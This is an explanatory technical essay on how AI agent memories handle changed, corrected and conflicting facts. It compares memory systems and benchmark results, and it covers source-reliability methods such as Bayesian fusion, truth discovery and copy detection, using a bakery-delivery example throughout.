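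Fuzzy linking files most sentences correctly, but the search can still fail to find them. For example, the slot for Marcelo Ebrard contains a sentence about "Ebrard", so a similarity search for his full name may return a different person's entry. This happened for 16.7% of the questions. Murshed addresses this by applying the same linking to the question. The program identifies the subject in the question, goes to that subject's slot and returns the most recent sentence there. Accuracy rose from 0.714 to 0.831, slightly higher than with perfect matching and ordinary search. It reached 0.912 when a table of short names was used for both the stored sentences and the questions.

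The language model did poorly, mainly because it too often reported no match. It was given the new sentence and four stored candidates, and had to pick the one that described the same fact, if any did. With short names, the right candidate was among the four 86.1% of the time, but the model often didn't pick it. The comparison is not quite fair because the model had no list of subjects, and Murshed tried only one model with one prompt.

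These scores also depend on a convenient list, which contained exactly the subjects of the questions. When Murshed expanded it from 468 entries to 2,995, the gap between fuzzy linking and perfect matching grew from 11.3 to 28.6 points. Fuzzy linking also misses some real nicknames, because comparing letters cannot connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. In a test that used real short forms where they existed, fuzzy linking on both sides scored 0.679, and linking with a complete table of those forms scored 0.959. For a wholesaler with a few hundred customers, a list of the names that drivers actually use is probably worth making.

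### The same attribute under different names

StaleBench provides little evidence about how well systems match attributes. Its 468 test facts have 467 different subjects, so identifying the subject is nearly always enough to find the fact. A wholesaler's memory, by contrast, holds many attributes of one bakery, and a model that extracts claims may call the same attribute "delivery_address" on Monday and "drop_off_location" on Thursday.

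In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) tested their system P-Mem, which stores each fact as a key and a value and keeps one cell per key. Given a stream of 455 facts with 239 distinct keys, the extraction model produced so many variant names for the same keys that the store ended up with 346 cells. As a result, an update to one cell left the outdated value active in another.

In P-Mem's repair, the program embeds each new key and finds the most similar existing one. If the similarity is at least 0.72, it prompts a model to label the two names "same" or "different". This reduced the store to 307 cells, and the proportion of questions answered with an outdated value fell from 9.4% to 4.7%.

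The model sees only the names, not the values, and it approved 37 of 133 proposed merges this way. When Qin and Lu included the values, it approved 2 of 135. They explain that equal values recur under different keys, as when a baker's place of birth and place of work are both Leeds, so a shared value is weak evidence of a shared attribute. The drop to two approvals suggests another reason to leave the values out. An update has a different value by definition, and a model that sees "14 Oak Street" beside "9 Pine Street" may conclude that these are two different things. But comparing names alone works only if the names are precise, and "bakery_address" could mean the address for goods or the address for invoices.

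The problem is larger in ordinary conversation. From 78 chat histories, a bigger extraction model produced 20,141 facts in 18,050 cells, so most cells held a single fact and few updates landed in the same cell as the claim they replaced. Qin and Lu then lowered the similarity required to merge keys from 0.85 to 0.70, without the same-or-different check. Outdated answers fell from 20.4% to 13.0%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 57.7%, because some of the new merges joined keys that should have stayed separate.

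### When separate events look like updates

If the driver reports a delivery of flour on 3 March and another on 10 March, both reports remain true, even though they share a subject and a relation and differ in date, just as an old value and its replacement would. An agent that drops the earlier report will undercount the deliveries.

Qin and Lu ran into this problem when P-Mem answered from original messages instead of cells. The program compared the retrieved messages in pairs. If two were similar enough and had different dates, a model judged whether they gave different values for the attribute in question. If it judged that they did, the program dropped the earlier message. This worked well for questions about a current value. But for questions that combine several items, such as how many films a user has watched, the program treated each film as a replacement for the one before. Accuracy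 on these 92 questions fell from 29.3% to 15.2%, and accuracy on the full set of 500 fell from 52.6% to 45.6%.

The right treatment is often clear from the question alone. Qin and Lu had a model read only the question and decide whether to drop earlier messages. With a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the counting questions stayed at 29.3%, while the share of outdated answers to questions about replaced values fell from 27.4% to 17.7%. A 4-billion-parameter model dropped messages for more than two-thirds of all questions, and accuracy on the counting questions fell to 22.8%.

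*ROAM* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it stores memories. Its merging prompt instructs the model to state stable attributes, such as a job or a location, only once, and to count an event twice only if it is repeatable and the two occasions are clearly different. This prevents double counting when two people report the same delivery, but it can miss a second delivery on the same day. Storing each report as a separate dated claim postpones the decision about whether to count one delivery or two until somebody needs the total.

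### Checks for missed and false matches

A builder can start with a few hundred claims from the agent's own logs and have a person group them by fact. Running the matcher on the same claims and comparing its groups with the person's gives the two counts in Murshed's table, split facts (missed matches) and mixed slots (false matches). Both counts are necessary because a matcher that never merges anything has no mixed slots. The run is worth repeating with short names, nicknames and reworded attributes, because exact-name matching would have passed the first run and failed the second.

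When the matcher misses a pair, the log should show whether the older claim was among the candidates. If it wasn't, the search needs work; otherwise, the comparison does. The average number of facts per key is a rougher check that needs no labels. In Qin and Lu's chat histories it was about 1.1, which is suspiciously low for attributes that people update often.

The most direct way to check for false matches is to read a sample of superseded claims beside the claims that replaced them. Murshed checked every overwrite made using the similarity threshold in a run where every sentence contained the full name. Of the 482 overwrites, 73 replaced a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store altogether. These errors can't be seen from the average accuracy, which was 0.859.

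Test cases should also include claims that ought to survive. *PACMI* (2026) tests whether new evidence invalidates the right chain of memories, and adds to each case a related memory that is still valid, one that merely looks similar and one that has nothing to do with the change. For the wholesaler, a first set might look like this:

| Stored claim | New message | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
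| Deliveries for Miller & Daughters go to 14 Oak Street | "Miller's is on Pine Street now" | Same attribute, change over time |
| Invoices for Miller & Daughters go to 14 Oak Street | "Miller's is on Pine Street now" | No conflict without further evidence |
| Miller's Hardware is at 20 Oak Street | "The Miller bakery has moved" | Different business |
| The bakery takes deliveries on Tuesdays | "They can take Fridays as well" | Both values hold |
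| The driver delivered flour on 3 March | "Dropped off flour today", sent on 10 March | Two events |
| The owner is allergic to sesame | "The owner is off sick with a cold" | Different attributes |

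## Whether to overwrite, keep both, or keep the old claim behind the new one

Once the agent recognizes that the driver's report conflicts with the stored address, it has to decide what to do with the two claims. Qin and Lu compare memory designs by when the system picks the current value and whether it keeps the rejected one.

| Design | When it picks the current value | The displaced claim | Typical failure |
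|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only archive | When somebody asks | Stays active | Outdated values come back, and the reader has to decide the same conflict again |
| Overwriting | On arrival | Disappears | Nobody can undo a mistaken update |
| Invalidation by date | On arrival | Stays in the store with an end date | No way to leave a conflict open or reopen an old claim |
| Replacement with a recorded reason | On arrival | Stays in the store with a status and a link | A wrong value stays current until somebody corrects it |

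The last design is P-Mem, the paper's own system. None of the designs erases one of the conflicting claims and then waits for the question before deciding between them, because there would be nothing left to decide.

### Keep everything and decide when somebody asks

An append-only archive stores the driver's report beside the owner's message and leaves both active. The argument for waiting to choose between them is that the system has the least information when a claim arrives. On 10 March, the agent cannot predict that the owner will separate deliveries from invoices five days later.

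*APEX-MEM* (Banerjee, Moshtaghi and colleagues, 2026) objects to "premature commitment to a single current state" for this reason. The system it describes, built at Amazon, never overwrites a fact. It links each extracted fact to the conversational event in which it came up, and stores it with a validity interval and the supporting text. To answer a question, an agent investigates the store with four tools. One runs read-only database queries, so the agent can sort claims by date or calculate a duration without relying on a model's arithmetic.

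With GPT-5, APEX-MEM correctly answered 88.88% of the questions in LoCoMo, a benchmark built on long conversations between two people, and its best result on LongMemEval was 86.2%. These are good scores, but they are weak evidence on whether waiting to settle conflicting claims is better than settling them early. With GPT-4o, APEX-MEM got 86.75% of LoCoMo's answerable questions right, slightly below the 87.52% that GPT-4o got with the whole conversation in its context window, so the model could do without a memory on conversations of that length.

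An agent that keeps old claims may act on one that nobody has retired. Zhou and colleagues measured this in the test where old notes left an agent worse off than having no memory. In each run, the agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden setting determined which tool worked. When the setting reversed, append-only memory succeeded 21.0% of the time. Their system, TEPA, which moves contradicted notes to an archive that ordinary searches skip, succeeded 95.0% of the time. The pattern was the same when the tasks involved real files. Fixed programs played the agent's part in these runs, so the figures measure how an active stale note affects an agent that relies on it, but not how often a language model would rely on one.

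A store that kept only the latest value for each key also scored 21.0%. In this test, it saved a tool only after the tool had worked. The agent rarely discovered the new tool while the old note was in place, so the store rarely had a new value to overwrite the note with.

TEPA can retire a note before it knows the replacement, because it counts results. If a note has *s* supporting and *f* conflicting observations, its estimated validity is

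*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

TEPA revokes the note if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The second condition is for notes with a long record, because after 20 successes a note would need 49 failures before *q* dropped below 0.3.

Counting works for lessons about tools, where every attempt produces a result. It works less well for an address, since the bakery moves once and one message from the owner ought to be enough. On 300 questions from another benchmark, where later statements directly supplied the new facts, TEPA and the store that kept the latest value both scored 89.0%, and append-only memory scored 58.3%.

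### Overwrite on arrival

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known overwriting scheme. For each new fact, the program finds the ten most similar memories, and a language model chooses one of four operations. ADD creates a memory if no equivalent exists, UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing memory, DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

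A model that followed these definitions would delete Oak Street on 10 March. Two days later it could also delete Pine Street, because the directory's entry contradicts it and the operations don't consider the source of a claim. By the time the owner explained that invoices still go to Oak Street, her original message would be gone from the memory and the Oak Street address would be attributed to the directory.

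Overwriting is attractive because it keeps the store small, with one answer per question. Compared with giving the model the whole conversation, Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens and had a 91% lower 95th-percentile response time. But most of that reduction comes from extracting short facts and retrieving a few of them, which a system that archived its old facts could also do.

Overwriting also prevents stale answers by removing the old claim, but only if the model issues the right operation. Qin and Lu fed Mem0 streams of facts in which later values silently replaced earlier ones. Mem0 gave the outdated value for 43.8% of the questions about replaced facts when the stream had 455 facts, and for 59.2% when it had 18,332. Mem0 was designed for conversations, not for streams like these. Still, the errors show that a system that overwrites can keep stale claims while also running the risk of deletion.

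### End the old claim without deleting it

The *Mem0* paper also describes a graph version, where a model marks outdated relations as invalid instead of removing them, so the system can still reason about the past. Graphiti, from Rasmussen and colleagues, does this with its "invalid" date. According to Yang and colleagues, the benefit is a faithful history of how things changed.

MemStrata, Yadav's system, matches claims by subject and relation using a fixed rule that needs no model call. It then closes the old claim's interval and links that claim to its successor. Yadav tested it on renamed functions, changed settings, new software versions and restructured interfaces, with 20 to 30 pairs of statements for each kind of change. The statements in each pair differed only in the changed value, so no word such as "deprecated" revealed the answer.

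A 7-billion-parameter model answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly with MemStrata, compared with 20% to 47% with similarity search. When the model using similarity search was not allowed to decline, it gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of the questions. With MemStrata, it did so for 3% of the questions about renamed functions and none of the others. Switching off the replacement rule cut average accuracy from 99% to 33%, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain. But every statement followed a template that made the subject, relation and value easy for a program to extract, and Yadav expects extraction to limit the results on messier language.

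A memory that keeps retired claims also needs a rule for when the reader should see them. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* divides a patient's memory into an active store and a history. For each question, a gate controls whether the model receives claims from the active store alone or from both. An entry that describes an earlier state can also go straight into the history. In the wholesaler example, the directory's outdated listing would belong there.

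Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, borrows the idea of revisions from systems that manage film and design files. A saved revision never changes, and a movable tag marks the current one. Links between claims record which conclusions depend on which, so when an address changes, the program can find the delivery route planned around the old one on Oak Street. Park contrasts this with Letta, a memory product that keeps text files in the version-control program Git. Git detects when two agents edit the same lines, but a person or a model has to settle the contradiction, and Git does not identify other files that relied on the old text.

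An end date can record that a claim stopped being true, but not that it was never true, or that two sources disagree and nobody knows who is right. If the driver had gone to the wrong bakery, Oak Street would wrongly have an end date of 1 March, and the system would need some way to remove that date.

### P-Mem's six operations

Each cell in P-Mem, such as the one for the bakery's delivery address, has at most one current value. A model compares every new fact with that value and chooses an operation. The operations change the status of claims and add links between them, but never delete anything.

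| Message | Operation | Current address afterwards | Effect on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, 10 March: "Bakery's at 9 Pine Street now" | Accept | 9 Pine Street | 14 Oak Street becomes "superseded" |
| The driver: "Sorry, I meant number 19, not 9" | Reject | 19 Pine Street | 9 Pine Street becomes "contradicted" |
| The driver: "Sorry, wrong bakery" | Revoke | 14 Oak Street | 9 Pine Street becomes "revoked" |
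| The directory, 12 March: 14 Oak Street | Contest | 9 Pine Street, flagged as contested | The directory's claim becomes an alternative |
| The owner, 15 March: goods go to Pine Street | Resolve | 9 Pine Street | The directory's claim becomes "contradicted" |
| A second driver: "They're at 9 Pine Street" | No change | 9 Pine Street | The current claim gains a supporting message |

The owner's message of 15 March resolves the conflict that the directory created. The other messages below the first are alternatives, each starting from the point where the agent has just accepted the driver's report.

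Accept and reject preserve the difference between a change and a correction. Revoke depends on the link that accept created between the new claim and the old one. To revoke the Pine Street claim, the program follows that link to the claim Pine Street replaced and makes it current again. A plain archive would also contain both addresses, but it wouldn't record that one had replaced the other. Revoking several times in a row goes back through the chain one claim at a time.

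The table shows the choices a careful person would make. P-Mem orders claims by arrival, and the model that chooses the operation does not weigh the authority of the source, so it might accept the directory's entry and restore Oak Street. The support count has a similar weakness, because a second driver who had spoken to the same shop assistant would also raise it.

None of the operations records that two conflicting claims are both true. P-Mem allows one current value per key, so the owner's instruction about invoices fits only if the extraction model has created a separate key for the invoice address. If the bakery takes deliveries on Tuesdays and later adds Fridays, the new value has to be "Tuesdays and Fridays", or Friday will replace Tuesday.

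### A fact that changes eight times

Qin and Lu tested revisions in a simulated household, using Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. In each of 140 cases, an object moved one, two, four or eight times, with reports of four other objects' moves in between. The agent then had to say where the object was. In the committed version, the model updated the object's cell after each report, and the answer came from that cell. In the raw version, a similarity search returned ten reports, most similar first, and the model had to work out the latest location from them.

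| Moves | Committed value | Raw search | Search with order tags | Object's own reports, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

The search nearly always found the object's reports, but the model failed to put them in order. Without tags, it could order them only by their wording ("moved from the shelf to the desk"). Even with a number in front of each report, it was wrong more than a third of the time after eight moves. A 35-billion-parameter model reading the untagged reports did little better than the small one, at 33.6%.

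In the last column, a program selected the object's own reports and sorted them. The small model was then right in 94.3% of the cases with eight moves, and the larger one in all of them. Most of the advantage behind the 100% therefore comes from having software select and sort the reports. A system can do that when the question arrives, as long as it has stored a key and a date with each claim. Committing early does leave less to read, about 30 characters per question instead of 641.

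Early commitment helps more when one answer depends on several current values. To find the depot that serves the bakery, an agent needs the bakery's present address and then the depot now responsible for that street. Qin and Lu tested 100 questions about single facts and 100 that combined facts on the stream of 455 facts. On the single-fact questions, search with order tags scored 94% and P-Mem scored 95%. On the combined questions, they scored 14% and 41%. The gap narrowed as the stream grew. With 18,332 facts, the scores were 8% and 11%, too small a difference to show which method is better.

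For a single revision, answering from the committed value was slightly less accurate than answering from the report, because turning a sentence into a key and a value sometimes loses information. When a report described the move indirectly, in two steps, the model answered 96.4% of questions correctly from the report and 92.9% from the committed value.

### Taking back a mistake

In the second test, the memory first received an object's correct location and then a false report that it had moved. A later message withdrew the false report without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the original location in all 140 cases, while the same system with retention switched off restored it in none.

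The zero follows from the setup, because the original location appeared nowhere else. By comparison, a raw archive recovered the location 97.9% of the time when the withdrawal came immediately, and 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came first. So an archive without special operations can also usually undo a mistake, though less reliably when other events come between the mistake and its withdrawal.

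Graphiti never restored the original location, although every store still contained it. It treated the withdrawal as another fact, and it has no operation that makes an invalidated link valid again. To return to an old claim, a system must therefore both keep the claim and have a procedure that finds and restores it.

### Holding a disagreement open

The third test presented two reports that placed an object in different locations, with nothing to suggest which was newer or more reliable. Eight unrelated events followed, and then a check established where the object was. Before the check, P-Mem recorded both locations in all 140 cases and flagged the conflict whenever a question came up. After the check, it gave the right location 97.9% of the time.

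A model reading from the raw archive also detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases. But after the check it was right only 57.1% of the time, because it re-evaluated all the reports for each question. Graphiti usually marked one of the two claims as no longer valid when the second arrived, leaving both valid in only 10.7% of its graphs. Its accuracy after the check was 39.3%.

These results show that the operations work when messages are short and clear. Qin and Lu acknowledge that nearly every update in their larger datasets called for "accept", and that they tested contesting and resolving only in this experiment. We don't know how often a model would recognize a disagreement in a driver's casual message.

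### Where settling on arrival loses

On ordinary chat histories, the committed values did worse than the original messages. Qin and Lu tested this with 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. They counted outdated answers only among the questions where the old and new values could be told apart.

| What the 4-billion-parameter model read | Correct | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
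| Original messages found by search | 69.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, after dropping messages that a later one replaced | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| Committed values | 52.6% | 33.3% |

The main cause was extraction. In one history, an aside about looking forward to owning a home changed a sum from $350,000 to $400,000. The small extraction model recorded neither amount, but a search of the messages found the passage. A larger extraction model recorded both amounts, but its committed values still did worse than the messages because it stored so many updates under new keys.

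If a claim never enters the memory, it can't become the current value, and the agent has no sign that anything is missing. This is a strong reason to keep the original messages searchable even when the system commits values, and to fall back on them when the committed value is old or absent.

### One answer or several

If a model resolves a conflict separately for each question, its answers may differ. Suppose it chooses Pine Street with probability *p* each time. Two independent choices then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for *p* = 0.9. When they disagree, the agent could print Pine Street on the delivery note but tell the bakery's accountant that the van is going to Oak Street.

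*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) calls this replay inconsistency and proposes a log of decisions. Each entry records the conflicting claims, the model, the prompt and the verdict. When the same conflict comes up again, the system reads the logged verdict instead of calling the model. Wang proves, for a formal model of database operations, that a system whose judge can vary will permit contradictory verdicts unless it has such a log or an equivalent.

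TOKI supports several ways to resolve a conflict between claims, and all of them keep the rejected claim. If a patient's record lists penicillin and a later entry says amoxicillin, the system can take the latest entry, take the one with the higher confidence, wait for a clinician to decide, or apply a written rule. It then stores the rejected claim in an audit row, which ordinary queries leave out but an investigator can read.

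Merging is safest for claims with the same meaning. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* mentions AriadneMem, a system that merges repeated static facts but keeps a change of state as a link between two claims. The loss Yadav found when MemStrata merged near-duplicates also appeared on long dialogues, where MemStrata answered 13% of the questions correctly with merging and 30% without it.

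When claims really differ, one reason to keep both is that the minority claim may be right, as the driver's was on 12 March. Merging by majority would have removed the one claim the agent needed. Keeping both also preserves the invoice address until the owner explains what it is for.

### Two precedents for keeping incompatible claims

Wikidata lets editors enter several statements about the same property of the same thing. A city can have a dozen population figures, each with its own date and references. Editors also rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. A simple query returns the preferred statements if there are any and the normal ones otherwise, but never the deprecated ones.

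The guidance for editors distinguishes a change from an error. A value that was once correct keeps its normal rank and gets an end date, while the current value becomes preferred. Statements that were never correct get the deprecated rank and stay on the page so that nobody adds them again in good faith. In the bakery example, Pine Street would be preferred, Oak Street would be normal with an end date of 1 March, and a mistyped house number would be deprecated. Two statements can both be preferred, so an unresolved disagreement needs no special treatment. The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to assign and revise the ranks.

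The second precedent handles conclusions as well as facts. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (Johan de Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. Earlier systems of this kind maintained one consistent set of beliefs and had to revise it whenever an assumption changed. De Kleer's system works with several incompatible sets at once.

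It gives each claim a label that lists the smallest consistent sets of assumptions from which the claim follows. Let *O* be the assumption that the directory is up to date and *D* the assumption that the driver went to the right bakery.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The van should go to 14 Oak Street | {*O*} |
| The van should go to 9 Pine Street | {*D*} |
| The bakery belongs on the Tuesday route, which covers both streets | {*O*}, {*D*} |

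The system also records that *O* and *D* cannot both hold, and it removes any set that contains both. The third claim follows from either assumption, so the agent can plan the Tuesday route before anyone has settled the address. If the driver withdraws his report, the agent stops assuming *D*. The Pine Street address then has no support, but the Tuesday route still follows from *O*, and the program doesn't have to work out either result again.

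The number of possible worlds doubles with each independent two-sided dispute, so ten disputes give 1,024. The labels list only minimal sets, but they can still become very long. The method also needs an exact record of what each conclusion depends on. De Kleer's system received this record from the program it served, but a language model doesn't provide one. For agent memory, the method is probably practical only for a few important disputes whose consequences a person or a program has written down.

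### Matching the design to the conflict

The evidence favors a mixture of designs, with the kind of difference determining what happens to the older claim.

| Kind of difference | The older claim | What a search returns by default |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Superseded, with an end date | The new value |
| Correction of an error | Marked as wrong for every date | The corrected value |
| Disagreement between sources | Open, beside its rival | A provisional value, with the dispute shown |
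| Difference of scope | Active, under its own key | The value that fits the purpose |
| Several values at once | Active | All current values |

If the agent cannot tell which row applies, it is usually safer to keep both claims and flag the pair. A wrongly superseded claim drops out of ordinary searches, possibly without anyone noticing. The flag has to reach the reader along with the claims, because without it a stale claim looks as good as the current one, which is the problem Zhou and colleagues measured.

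Plain overwriting suits values that stop being useful within minutes and that another system records anyway, such as a van's current position. An append-only archive suits the original messages, because they are the only source for recovering facts that the extraction model missed, and a corrected extraction program can be rerun on them.

### What it costs to keep the old claims

Storage is the smaller concern. For one LongMemEval history of about 48 sessions, P-Mem with the small extraction model saved 325 facts, which took up 0.62 megabytes. The search index took up 2.8 megabytes because it holds a list of 2,560 numbers for each cell. A displaced value shares a cell with the current one and needs no index entry of its own, so keeping it adds about 2 kilobytes of text. Giving each old version its own index entry would add roughly another 10 kilobytes per version, and the old versions could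 crowd the current ones out of the search results, as they did in the dated search that Niksarli and Baheti tested.

Reading the messages takes more computation than storing the facts. Extraction took one model call per session, some 157,000 tokens per history and 13 seconds on a single H200, a data-center processor. Graphiti needed 15.6 seconds for each 1,000-character passage with the 4-billion-parameter model and 133 seconds with the 35-billion-parameter model, but the larger model raised its score on single-fact questions from 15% to 77%.

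Qin and Lu also calculated how many questions it takes before extraction saves more tokens than it uses. Reading twelve committed values instead of twelve original messages saves about 2,300 tokens per question, so the system makes up the 157,000 tokens used for extraction after roughly 70 questions. Reading the whole history takes about 106,000 tokens per question, so compared with that, extraction saves tokens overall by the second question. A wholesaler whose agent looks up the same customers every morning would pass 70 questions within a few months, but for a chat history that somebody consults once, extraction would use more tokens than it saved.

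## Choosing between sources that disagree, or leaving the question open

On the evening of 12 March, the wholesaler's agent has two claims for Oak Street, from the owner and the web directory, and one for Pine Street, from the driver. Keeping all three claims does not settle where the van should go when the next delivery leaves in the morning. The agent can follow a rule that picks one address, or it can leave the question open and find another way to act.

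### Five rules for one dispute

| Rule | Result on 12 March | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Latest wins | Oak Street, from the directory | Old information arrives late, or the value keeps switching |
| Majority wins | Oak Street, by two to one | Sources copy each other or share an error |
| Fixed ranking, with the owner first | Oak Street | The top source's claim is out of date or about something else |
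| Learned reliability | Depends on each source's record | The agent has few past cases to learn from, or cases of a different kind |
| Abstention | No address | Somebody has to act anyway |

The agent sends the flour to the wrong street under all three of the simplest rules. "Latest wins" would pick the driver's claim if the agent sorted by when each source last observed the bakery, but sorting that way wouldn't settle a disagreement between two people who looked on the same day. The majority is made up of an outdated listing and a message from the owner, who later explains that it was about invoices. The fixed ranking relies on that same message because the owner normally knows her own address best.

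Ranking official records above people is no safer. In a test case by Yang, Xu and colleagues, a clinic's record lists ibuprofen as unsafe for a child. The child's mother says the pediatrician advised it, and she suspects that the clinic mixed up two patients with similar names. The higher-ranked record may describe another child, but overruling it could harm her child if she is wrong.

### When one good source outweighs two poor ones

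Suppose instead that the agent knows how often each source is right. The owner, who is right 90% of the time, gives Pine Street. Two directories, each right 60% of the time, list Oak Street. One of the two addresses must be correct, and the agent considers them equally likely before it has any reports. A majority vote gives Oak Street.

Bayes' rule compares how probable these three reports would be if the bakery were on Pine Street, as the owner says, with how probable they would be if it were on Oak Street, as both directories say.

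Pine Street: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

Oak Street: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The equal priors cancel, so the probability of Pine Street is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%.

Odds give the same result more quickly. A source that is right with probability *A* multiplies the odds of its answer by *A*/(1 − *A*), which is 9 for the owner and 1.5 for each directory. Two directories together contribute a factor of only 2.25, and it would take six independent directories to outweigh the owner.

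Now suppose the second directory copied its entry from the first. The two entries would then match wherever the bakery was, so the second adds no evidence. With only one directory in the calculation, the probability of Pine Street is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, six points higher than when both were counted. The mistake matters more with six directories, five of which copied the sixth. An agent that treated them as independent would put Pine Street at 44% instead of 86%, which would change the address it favors.

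The number of possible wrong answers matters too. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives a general formula in which a source that errs is equally likely to give any of *n* false values. Each source contributes a factor of *nA*/(1 − *A*). With ten possible wrong addresses, two independent directories would rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement would count for much more. The formula would give Oak Street 69%, despite the owner's claim. If one directory had copied the other, Pine Street would be ahead again, at 79%. For a bakery that may have moved, the version with two answers fits better, because directories that miss a move all keep the old address.

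### Truth discovery and the problem of copies

An agent rarely knows in advance how accurate a source is, for example that a directory is right 60% of the time. Database researchers faced the same problem when they combined data from many websites, and their methods became known as truth discovery. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain that these methods share a principle: a source gets a high weight if it often provides true information, and a value counts as true if sources with high weights support it. Because the weights and values depend on each other, most methods start with some set of weights, estimate the most probable values, use those values to revise the weights, and repeat until the results hardly change.

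The survey illustrates this with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and one lists Hawaii, so a majority vote gives Kenya. The source that lists Hawaii is also right about the other five politicians, while the others make several mistakes. Truth discovery therefore gives that source enough weight to outweigh the other two.

The procedure can also reinforce its own mistakes. If several sources share the same errors, they agree with each other at the start, so they appear reliable and gain weight. Copying produces this pattern. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copied from a third. The three matching lists outvoted the only fully correct source on three of the five researchers. Without the two copies, a plain vote was right about four researchers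 and tied on the fifth, and considering the sources' accuracy broke the tie.

Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. There is usually one true value and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom on the same error. Suppose two directories are each right 60% of the time, and each entry has ten possible wrong addresses. If the directories are independent, the probability that both list the same wrong address for an entry is 0.4 × 0.4 / 10 = 1.6%. If one copies 80% of its entries from the other, the probability is about 32%. One shared mistake multiplies the odds that one copied from the other by about 20, whereas one shared correct address multiplies them by only about 1.5.

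Outdated entries complicate the test. Two directories that separately recorded the bakery's address in 2025 would now share a mistake even though neither copied the other. Dong and colleagues limit this version of their method to facts that don't change. For the delivery, it hardly matters whether one directory copied the other, because both listings predate the move.

Detecting copies from the data alone also takes a lot of computation. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) cites a finding that websites disagreed on 70% of data items, even in fields such as stock prices and flights. It criticizes existing methods for comparing every shared item between every pair of sources in each round. An agent that stores provenance can often avoid this work, because its records may already show a common source. The statistical methods also need many overlapping claims from the same sources, but a wholesaler's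 memory may contain only one entry from a given directory.

### Why one reliability score is not enough

A single figure such as "right 60% of the time" doesn't show what kind of mistake a source makes. Suppose a directory still lists the old address for 90% of businesses that moved in the past month, and lists the correct address for 98% of those that stayed. An entry for Oak Street is then almost useless as evidence that the bakery has stayed, because the entry is almost as likely if the bakery has moved. It multiplies the odds of Oak Street by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. An entry for Pine Street would be quite good evidence that the bakery has moved, because it would multiply the odds of a move by at least 5.

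An error profile, or confusion matrix, records this information in a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the source might give. The invented example below is for people's reports of how many of their own meals were home-cooked.

| True share | Reports under 40% | Reports 40–69% | Reports 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 40–69% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
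| 70% or more | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Because these people exaggerate, a report of "70% or more" favors the top band over the middle one by only 0.95/0.60, or 1.6 to 1. A report of "40–69%" favors the middle band over the top one by almost 9 to 1, since few people in the top band would understate how much they cook.

To combine sources, a program takes each possible answer *v*, starts with its prior probability *P*(*v*), and multiplies by the entry in each source's matrix for what that source reported:

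score(*v*) = *P*(*v*) × ∏ₛ *C*ₛ[*v*, *r*ₛ]

Here *r*ₛ is the report from source *s*, and *C*ₛ[*v*, *r*ₛ] is the probability of that report if *v* is true. The agent chooses the answer with the highest score. Multiplying the probabilities treats the sources' errors as independent, so the agent has to remove copies first.

### A test with five biased sources

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, compared such profiles with simpler rules and with language models. A program generated 30 days of events for each of 480 fictional people and then produced five distorted views of them:

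- a personal profile, based on early behavior and sometimes out of date
- a planner, which is optimistic
- the person's own daily reports, which exaggerate sleep, healthy eating and exercise but understate work and social life
- a log of payments and working hours, which is accurate but incomplete
- a device log with missing days

There were 18 questions about each person, such as how many nights they slept at least seven hours. Each question had three or four possible answers. Repeating the process with four random seeds gave 34,560 instances. The true answers were known because the program had generated the events.

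| Method | Used labeled examples | Correct when answering everything |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 68.8% |
| Best single source for each question | Yes | 77.3% |
| Learned error profiles | Yes | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with a description of each source's biases | No | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same description | No | 70.0% |

Majority voting did worse than relying on one well-chosen source, because several biased sources can outvote an accurate one. In one case, a person had cooked 52 of 92 meals at home (57%). The planner listed home cooking as a priority every day, the person's own reports implied 72%, and the log contained delivery orders but no groceries or cooking. All three supported "70% or more", so a majority vote gave the wrong answer. The profile supported the correct band, though partly by luck, since it described only the first 13 days. The learned profiles gave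 the correct answer.

Knowing the direction of a bias helped much less than knowing how often it changes the answer. A method with hand-written bias directions reached 69.2%, barely above a majority vote. Describing the biases in the prompt raised the four language models' scores by 0.8 to 5.9 points. In the home-cooking instance, GPT-5.4 answered correctly only without the description.

The comparison between learned profiles and prompted models is unequal, so it doesn't show that a formula reasons better than a language model. In each run, the profiles came from 216 people whose true answers the program had, while the models in the table had no such examples. When Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky gave GPT-5.4 three solved examples per question, its score rose from 68.9% to 75.4% on the one seed they tried. The results still show that a record of past errors is valuable and that a general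 warning about bias is a poor substitute for one.

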